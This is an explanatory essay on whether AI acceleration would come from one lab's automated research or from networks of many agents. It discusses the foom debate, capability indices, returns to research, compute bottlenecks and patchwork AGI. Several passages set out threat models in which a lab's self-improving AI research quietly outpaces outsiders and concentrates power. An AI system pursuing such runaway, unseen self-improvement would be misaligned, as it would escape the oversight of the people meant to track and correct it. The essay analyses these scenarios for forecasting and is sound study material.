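# How to tell whether AI acceleration comes from one lab or from many interacting systems

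## The question and the terms needed to ask it

AI research aims to make artificial intelligence systems more capable. People invent training methods, write code, gather data, run experiments and decide which results to build on. AI systems can now do part of this work, so progress in AI can speed up further progress. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual activities could design a still better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement is a broader term. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it.

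A lab (an organisation that builds AI models) trains a model that can write code. The lab's researchers use it for some of their routine work, such as fixing bugs and setting up experiments. They can then run more experiments each month and find improvements sooner. The next model includes those improvements and takes over more of the routine work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the software feedback loop and puts its main delay, the time needed to train a new leading model, at about three months. AI can also help design better chips and eventually help make more of them, though new chip factories take years to build.

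The AI theorist Eziezer Yudkowsky used bonds to explain the loop in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). If an investor puts a constant sum into bonds and never reinvests the returns, the total return is y = m × t, where t is time and m is the rate. If the investor uses the returns to buy more bonds, dy/dt = m × y, and the total grows as e^(mt), as with compound interest. Yudkowsky expected an AI that rewrites itself either to fizzle out quickly or to take off, and thought outcomes in between were very unlikely. One commenter under the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. That seems right, since a loop can exist and still be too slow for anyone to notice.

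AI acceleration is an increase in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, so a field that improves quickly but at a steady pace is not accelerating.

### Three kinds of acceleration

AI progress could speed up in several ways. In single-lab acceleration, the main driver is one organisation's AI doing that organisation's AI research. In distributed acceleration, improvements pass between many organisations and their AI systems, and none of them is essential. In common-cause acceleration, several labs speed up at once because they share an input, such as a growing supply of chips, without contributing to one another's progress.

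Common-cause acceleration, in which labs speed up because of something that affects them all, is easy to forget. Five labs that speed up in the same year may appear to be helping one another even if they aren't. Similarly, a class's marks can all rise because the school bought better textbooks, without the students sharing homework.

Thought experiments can distinguish single-lab, distributed and common-cause acceleration. If the leading lab were removed, most of the speed-up would disappear under single-lab acceleration, but most of it would survive under the other two. If every lab remained but no papers, models, tools or staff could move between them, distributed acceleration would fade, while common-cause acceleration would continue unless the supply of chips were also frozen.

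Chips can be a common cause of acceleration or part of distributed acceleration. If investors pay for more factories and every lab buys the output, the chips are a common cause. If a lab's AI helps a chip company design better chips, and those chips help other labs build better AI, an improvement has passed between organisations and the acceleration is distributed. The chips may be identical in both cases. Mixed cases are possible, and probably likely, which is why the definition of single-lab acceleration contains the word "mainly".

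### Systems are not organisations

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. A company might run ten thousand agents on its own research, and they might split up the work, check one another's code and share findings. Any resulting acceleration would still be single-lab, because one organisation chooses the problems, keeps the results and can switch everything off. A few dozen labs with one model each could produce distributed acceleration with far fewer systems if they all built on one another's published results.

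So the number of agents measures how much AI labour there is, but it is weak evidence of which kind of acceleration that labour produces. Three cases show how broadly the definitions apply.

A lab's internal fleet of agents is the simple case. If the fleet speeds up the lab's research, that counts as single-lab acceleration, even when the agents read public papers and use free software written by outsiders. Nearly all research relies a little on outsiders, so the classification depends on where most of the gain comes from.

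Another case is an outside firm that rents a lab's model over the internet and builds a product on it. If the product writes insurance letters, AI is spreading but AI research has not sped up. If the product is a tool for running AI experiments and several labs adopt it, improvements are passing between organisations. Whether this is distributed acceleration depends on what happens if the lab withdraws its model. If the firm can switch to a rival's model in a week, it does not depend on any one lab. If it has no adequate substitute, neither definition fits. The lab is essential, which rules out distributed acceleration, but the research is not the lab's own, which rules out a pure single-lab case. It is better to call this case mixed.

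The last case is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People outside the original developer make it faster or better at mathematics and publish their methods, and other developers build the changes into their own models. This is a very clear example of distributed acceleration, since nobody can recall the copies. It would not count as distributed acceleration if the outsiders were only rediscovering what the leading labs did a year earlier, which is catching up, or if their progress stalled whenever the original developer stopped releasing new models, which would mean that developer was essential.

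### Where the question came from

The argument predates the technology. In September 1999, the economist Robin Hanson wrote on a mailing list that he found it hard to take seriously the fear that a small lab could take over the world with nanotechnology. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky (1999) mostly agreed, but made an exception for a world in which AI could already do part of the design work.

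Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in blog posts from November and December 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints. ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

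The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968 and tried to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea.

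Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they need inputs from one another. Yudkowsky remarked that the list should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and when summarizing *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still put the question in nearly those words, as one project against a whole economy.

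*Total Nano Domination* (2008), part of Yudkowsky's case for local growth, concedes that people had used computers to build better computers for decades without any group or country compounding that into a lasting lead. It attributes this to supply chains. Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and could improve neither. A group's gains compound only through the work it does itself, so a runaway lead becomes more plausible as the group brings more of that work in-house. By this reasoning, a lab that automates its research but still buys its chips has brought only part of the process in-house.

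In a post of 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky discussed Hanson's alternative and warned that he might be attacking a straw man. As he understood it, a large and varied population of AIs, each competent in its own domains, would trade knowledge and skills. The collective would improve itself rapidly, though no single member could do all the work. Yudkowsky thought the trading would be too hard. He argued that two AIs that see the same apple form their own concepts of it, so their later thoughts are effectively in different languages. He also noted that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought "cognitive content" off the shelf. He concluded that improvements would stay in the system that made them, but allowed that AIs of a single design might manage to trade if someone built them for it.

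Hanson answered three days later that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of styles and then converges on standards. He added that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share enough to let improvements accumulate.

On sharing, later developments have supported Hanson. Developers converged on similar designs, and an open-weight model is more or less the off-the-shelf cognitive content that Yudkowsky could not find. But Hanson also dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture as "pure fantasy", and that is close to how labs now build language models. In partial defence of Hanson, the data is mostly human writing, and he did say that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human content. Yudkowsky's exception has also held up. Ten thousand copies of one model share a design and can easily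 trade findings inside a company that need not share them with anyone. If improvements stay local today, secrecy is probably a bigger reason than incompatibility between AI systems.

Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which has made his side of the argument look dated. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the researcher Paul Christiano as the later leading advocate of gradual progress, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. That later dispute is largely about speed, which is separate from locality, since one lab could pull ahead slowly and a trading economy of labs could advance very quickly. The patchwork AGI hypothesis, on which general intelligence first appears in a network of specialised systems, is a later version of the trading economy idea.

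### Putting models on one scale

Nobody can run the imaginary experiments, so the evidence has to come from measurements, starting with capability. Capability is usually measured with a benchmark, which is a standard test with a score. Once the leading models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer measure further improvement. A capability index avoids this problem by estimating one score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, so that models from different dates can be compared.

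The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known index of AI capabilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. If enough models have taken both test A and test B, their results show how much harder B is. A model that took only B can then be placed on the same scale as a model that took only A.

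Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

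Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are meaningful only when compared with one another. In principle, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI reports that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. So time horizons can grow exponentially while the ECI rises linearly. On this scale, acceleration means that the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached by each date, starts to rise faster.

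The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing budgets. This is a strength, because a bend in the line cannot come from an assumption about trends, but it also means that the bend does not show who caused it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, offers the method as a way to detect rapid accelerations, including the kind that automated AI research might bring, but attributing an acceleration is much harder than detecting it.

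There are other reasons to be careful with the index. Epoch AI concedes in its web summary of the paper that a single number oversimplifies. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four skill axes instead, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the leaders. According to a page of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

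### When an observation counts as evidence

A steeper line is important news, but it barely helps to choose between the three kinds of acceleration, because all three produce one. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Yudkowsky made this point in passing in a 2008 comment under Hanson's reply, where he said that following Bayes' rule means updating on evidence that seems more likely in one case than in another. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

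The numbers in this example are invented. An observer gives even odds to single-lab and distributed acceleration, then learns that the leading lab has widened its lead over the past year. The observer assigns this a probability of 0.6 under single-lab acceleration and 0.3 under distributed acceleration. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds become two to one in favor of single-lab acceleration, a probability of about 67%. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 would give the same result, because only the ratio matters. The observer then learns that the frontier line has steepened, and assigns this a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

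An observer who started at four to one for distributed acceleration would end at two to one after the same news about the lead. The two observers still disagree, though both updated their odds by the same factor and neither made a mistake.

With a third hypothesis, an observation can help with one comparison but not another. Suppose all the leading labs speed up within the same six months, and the probability of this (the numbers are again invented) is 0.2 under single-lab acceleration and 0.6 under both distributed and common-cause acceleration. The observation then favors each of the other two hypotheses over single-lab acceleration by three to one, but it doesn't help distinguish them from each other.

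An observer can multiply the ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent. Two independent observations that each have a ratio of 2 give a combined ratio of 4. But when a follower falls further behind the leader in index points and also takes longer to reach the leader's old scores, both observations may come from the same few benchmark results. Multiplying their ratios would then count much of the evidence twice.

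## The case that one lab's automated research pulls ahead

The most developed argument for single-lab acceleration comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which starts from a lab whose AI can do every task in AI research and whose stock of chips has stopped growing. Forethought thinks it plausible that progress would keep accelerating through software alone, and calls this a software intelligence explosion. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the model's design, the training method, the data and the tools that people build around the finished model. Real labs keep buying chips, and AI can help design better ones, so assuming a fixed stock makes the case harder to prove.

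### One trip round the loop

The loop starts when the lab finishes training a model. Training takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips that trained the model can then run many copies of it. In 2025, Forethought estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The copies do research, and some of what they find lets the same chips do more. For example, they might find a way to run or train a model with half the computation. The lab can then run twice as many AI researchers, or use the saved computation to train better ones, and these researchers look for the next improvement.

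Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many automated researchers a single company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way.

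This argument assumes that AI at the level of a human expert will cost no more to run than today's systems, which may well be wrong at first. Forethought considers a case in which the AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, about as many as a leading lab already employs. Later efficiency gains would lower the cost, so expensive early systems would delay the effect more than prevent it.

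### Returns to research

Every discovery also uses up an easy idea, so the next one takes more work. Forethought uses a hypothetical lab to show how this can slow progress even as the workforce keeps doubling. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months.

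Suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. The pair finishes it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to a finite total, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months, so by this arithmetic the software becomes infinitely good in month eight. Nobody expects that, since physical limits would slow progress first, but people disagree about how far the software could improve before those limits slow it.

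The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research put into it. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many automated researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones take the following times.

| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
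|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

In the top row, progress is slowing, yet software still improves 32-fold in 300 days. A lab could therefore pull far ahead of its rivals even with r below 1, if automation gave it a fast start that they didn't get.

Before research is automated, researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth of human research effort with the growth of AI efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this with recent data. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold, which makes r about 1.07. The paper also lists earlier estimates, some of which are shown here with their 90% or 95% intervals.

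| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Recent AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Forethought's own guess was about 1 to 4, because most such figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and skills that no earlier model had. It then accounted for a fixed stock of chips, which lowered the guess to about 0.5 to 2.

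Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would speed up under the more favourable estimates. In their model, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ − β), where A is software quality, λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaging the estimates for three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. This figure is somewhat sensitive to λ, which models of research usually keep at or below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ = 1 and the same ratio r = λ/β, the calculation gives about 23 months.

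### Why the gains might stay in one lab

If five labs automate their research and each has r above 1, five loops run at once, so the single-lab position needs a further argument. Part of that argument is that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, as Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose the toy lab whose doublings keep getting shorter has a rival that follows exactly the same path, always two months behind. After one doubling, the leader's software is twice as good as the rival's. After four doublings it is about four times as good, and after six about eight times.

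Automation could also make it easier for the leading lab to keep its discoveries secret. Human researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, but Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that AI systems doing research will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor. Chan and colleagues add that labs use new research systems internally first, so a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Early internal use also gives the leader better tools than its competitors. If a new generation arrives every three months and the lab releases each one a generation late, everyone outside does research with a model one generation behind the lab's own.

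An outsider who guesses the right idea may still lack the compute to test it at a useful scale. Reasons like this one led Forethought to conclude, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company.

The point about compute also complicates the case for one lab pulling ahead. If experiments need so many chips that outsiders can't compete, a lab with a fixed stock of chips may soon run short too. If experiments need few chips, the explosion is easier to start, but rivals can also catch up more easily. The argument works best if research needs more chips than most rivals have but no more than the leader has. Even then, compute does little to protect the leader from the two or three other labs that have about as much of it.

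### Whether the chips become the bottleneck

AI research is largely experimental. A million brilliant researchers with nothing to run their experiments on might not get far. Economists describe this sort of problem with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, α is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how well one input can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative, each input is a bottleneck for the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by a co-author of the Forethought report, sets α to 0.5 and today's values of K, L and Y to 1. If ρ = −0.2, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, which leaves Y = 0.5^(−5) = 32. An unlimited supply of perfect researchers would therefore speed up progress by at most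 about 30 times.

Epoch AI had raised the objection using a figure from American manufacturing. That figure corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up just below 6. Economists' estimates give ceilings from about 2 to about 100. The formula also gives the speed-up before the ceiling is reached.

| Research labour, relative to today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
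| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The essay puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 and concludes that the bottleneck would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to underestimate the bottleneck, since the table shows a threefold difference when labour has grown 1,000-fold. But the single-lab position could still hold with a ceiling of 30, because a lab going 30 times faster while its rivals carried on as before would pull very far ahead, even if diminishing returns slowed it later.

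There are good reasons to distrust the economists' estimates of ρ here. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and applying them here means extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. They reflect the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also get smarter and faster. Estimates also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise.

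A commenter under the essay found a deeper problem, which is that the formula yields a low ceiling only if labour and compute happen to be in balance today. Nobody has shown that they are. In a world with all of today's compute but only one slow researcher, Bob, someone could set Bob's output to 1, apply the same formula, and conclude that no number of researchers would ever go more than a few times faster than Bob. That conclusion would be wrong, since real labs exceed that limit.

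The essay's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and their number doesn't grow. But such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and the essay reports no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result.

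This exchange matters a lot even without a ceiling. With ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). At the essay's α of 0.5, doubling the researchers with K fixed raises output by only 41%. That halves the effective r, so even the language-model estimate of 1.89 drops to about 0.95. If the number of experiments doubles along with efficiency, r returns to its full value. The result therefore depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. The essay gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

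### Research that has to happen in order

Even if the lab has all the compute it wants, doubling the number of researchers might not help, because two teams can write the same paper and the second copy adds almost nothing. The usual growth models allow for some duplication, but they also assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

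AI research has delays of both kinds. Some computations within a training run must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips only let the lab start more runs side by side. The researchers must also divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example.

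The outcome depends on how fast that technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research labour, the standard result holds, and r determines whether an explosion occurs. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research labour, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continual acceleration. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

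Copies of one model can exchange findings easily, but they share blind spots. Trammell regards this as a severe limitation today and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Labs may eventually train more varied AI researchers. Until they do, this limitation favours a world with several labs and several kinds of model over a single lab.

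Training time is a related delay. Ord shows that progress can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. Forethought answers that labs can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Labs can also improve a model after its main training run. One lab could get well ahead even if both methods eventually stopped working.

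### Work that AI can't yet do

A lab that automates 95% of its research may still be limited by the last 5%. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical newsletter essay from 2025, argues that the important part of AI research is messy. In this view, researchers make progress by poking around in data, following hunches and sometimes getting lucky, whereas AI systems are good at improving a score that somebody has already defined. A proponent replied in the comments that the forecast the essay criticises already accounts for this. It assumes that automating coding gives a limited speed-up, and that large ones come only when AI is better than people at research as a whole.

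Some evidence now supports this case. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem and, in some situations, are better at predicting which research ideas will work. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete.

Tadepalli's model accounts for the leftover work by using separate returns figures for efficiency, the 1.07 above, and capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold up the research. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli estimated from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about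 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability figure is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so hard-to-automate tasks seem to be the smaller obstacle, at least in a model that leaves out compute for experiments.

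### How much the estimates of r can bear

Estimating r requires proxies for research and software quality, and the available ones are poor. The language-model estimate of 1.89 is based on a count of people who publish papers in the field, which leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. It also uses the cost of training a model to measure progress, although the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. Most estimates also contain errors in the other direction, because they ignore improvements made after the main training run and treat quality as if it were quantity. As Tadepalli notes, the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

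The growth of compute is probably the most serious confounder. Research staff and chips increased together, so some of the gains that appear to come from research may come from the chips. One group of researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, 2,700-fold of that came from changes that help mainly at large scale. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over eleven years, which would put r at roughly 0.1. Tadepalli gives this estimate some weight alongside three much higher ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data.

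Another difficulty for the single-lab case is that the field-wide estimates of r describe a research community that published much of its work. A lab that stops sharing to protect its lead may also hear less from others, and either way its AI replaces only its own researchers. If the lab's progress used to depend on outside ideas, its r is lower than the field's, but nobody has measured a closed lab's r.

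More curve-fitting on the same history is unlikely to settle this. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Experiments could help more. A lab could randomly assign different compute budgets to similar research teams and compare what they discover. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which extra agents only repeat one another's work. It is harder to check whether the results carry over to frontier models, because that requires a frontier lab's chips.

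### What the single-lab position predicts

If one lab's private discoveries drive the acceleration, other labs should fall further behind in time, because they continue at roughly their old pace and take longer and longer to reach each level the leader has passed. If the lag stayed flat or shrank during a year of clear acceleration, that would be evidence against one lab pulling ahead. The gap in capability is a weaker test because it can widen even when both labs follow the same path, as it did for the toy lab and its rival. Unreleased models make both the time lag and the capability gap harder to measure.

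Labs that automate more of their research should speed up more, and only after they automate it. If labs that use little AI in research accelerate in the same months as the leader, the cause is probably something all the labs share.

The leader's software should also improve faster than its spending on chips and staff can explain. This prediction fails if efficiency gains slow whenever the lab's supply of chips stops growing.

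Interconnects proposes tracking the share of a lab's chips devoted to research, which accountants could check. If extra research compute brought extremely rapid progress, labs would prioritize research over serving customers, and this share would rise. A falling share would be evidence against a strong feedback loop, but not very strong evidence, because a lab may need revenue from customers to buy its next chips.

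A lab whose progress comes from its own discoveries should depend less and less on outside research. If the leader's new models keep relying on methods that other organisations published in the past year or two, its research isn't the closed loop that the position describes.

The explosive version, with r above 1, predicts that if chips and human staff stay roughly constant, each doubling of software efficiency should take less time than the one before, for several doublings in a row. One jump followed by a steady pace would refute that version but not the milder one, in which automation raises the leader's speed once. A few generations with large gains wouldn't be enough to confirm the explosive version, since, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive any sooner.

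## The case that acceleration is spread over many systems and organisations

A lab with very productive automated researchers could still owe most of its progress to other organisations' discoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations each find one improvement a month, and that half of each one's findings reach the other nine. Each organisation can then build on 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 improvements a month. If one organisation shuts down, the others still have 5 each. If it instead stops sharing, it keeps its 5.5 while the others drop to 5, so secrecy gives it a lead of only 10%. Hanson made a similar point in 2008 when he wrote that loners rarely beat groups that share.

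So far the pace is steady. It becomes distributed acceleration if the improvements make each organisation's AI better at finding further improvements, so that one improvement a month becomes two, then four. People have argued that acceleration is distributed based on the division of labour among agents, the social nature of intelligence, and the number of companies it takes to make a chip. These arguments need separate tests, because a result that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

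### Specialised agents that trade tasks

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI progress can speed up further AI progress without any system rewriting its own code. He observed that AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as devising training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better model designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. Each newly automated task speeds up the research, including research into automating the rest.

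Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a page, and the client may be another program. When someone describes a new service they want, one system clarifies the request, another suggests designs, and others build, test, monitor and upgrade the product. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can grow to cover any task. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent, though no single system in it needs to be.

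It is less clear who would own the collection of services. Drexler expected research capacity to be widely distributed, and found it hard to imagine one system with more capability than the world outside it. But he also wrote that automated research is compatible with strong centralisation, and that fast-improving private tools could open wide gaps between competing groups. One of his supporting arguments favours large operators: a developer that pools the experience of all its self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, far more than a small rival can. CAIS is therefore mainly a claim about how work is divided among services. A single lab could run all of them on its own chips, and the acceleration would then come from that one lab.

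Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a similar idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this range of ability appears first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, agent A is asked for a financial report and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and A combines everything into a summary. People might do some of the work the agents can't, such as physical tasks, while the agents set the objectives.

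The main reason to expect such a network is cost. Most tasks don't need the best model, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 per task, and a small one costs $1 and can handle nine tasks in ten. A firm that sends each task to the cheapest adequate model pays an average of $1.90 per task. Tomašev and colleagues expect savings like this to create demand for many specialised agents and for software that routes work among them. They think specialists might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper.

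The agents also have to find and communicate with one another, which common protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent make easier. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and general ability will emerge late. If it becomes almost effortless, general ability could emerge suddenly, perhaps when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

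### Shared models and one-off gains

Part of the patchwork case is already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As individual models become more general, fewer jobs need a team of models to cover all the skills involved.

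The cost argument has held up better, but it is weakest for AI research. A routine report needs only an adequate answer, but a lab choosing its next training method may gain so much from a slightly better answer that it pays for the best model every time. The nine easy tasks could then go to specialists across the economy while the tenth, which advances AI, stays with the frontier model.

Training costs also favour concentration, even where specialists are cheaper to run. If training a general model cost $5 billion and adapting it to one task cost $1 million, a thousand specialists adapted from it would cost $6 billion in total. Training each from scratch to the same standard would cost $5 trillion. A market with thousands of agent companies may therefore run on two or three labs' models. If those labs stopped releasing new models, the agents might soon stop improving much.

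Tomašev and colleagues count shared models as an advantage, because copies of one model are less likely to work at cross-purposes. Sharing a model helps the network act as a unit, but it makes the members less independent. A stronger reply is that an agent company can switch to a rival lab's model or an open-weight one, though this works only if those models are nearly as capable.

Defenders can also point to "scaffolding", the tools and instructions that agent companies build around a model, which can give an agent skills that the bare model lacks. This is a good reply only if the labs learn from that work when they build their next models. Otherwise, the progress still comes from the labs, and other companies are just applying it.

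Another problem is that a network of agents accelerates AI only if enough of its output goes into making better agents. Four agents that can write a financial report together have raised what AI can do, but perhaps only once. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a jump in collective ability could help AI gain further abilities faster, and they propose market controls to prevent this, but they don't estimate how strong the effect would be.

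Drexler has a better answer, because the services his systems exchange include AI development. A patchwork could work the same way if some of its agents designed better routing software, which would improve the network without any new model. Neither account addresses whether such gains would compound. The field-wide estimates of the returns parameter, r, probably apply better to a network than to a closed lab.

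### A mathematical argument for teams of agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to prove that a team of specialised agents learns far more efficiently than one large model. In their setup, every input is a point in a space with D dimensions. There are K kinds of task, and the inputs for each kind lie on a thin surface with at most d dimensions, much as a sheet of paper has two dimensions although it sits in a three-dimensional room. A router sends each input to the agent that specialises in that kind of task. With N training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are roughly:

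single model: N^(−1/D)

team of agents: K × N^(−1/d)

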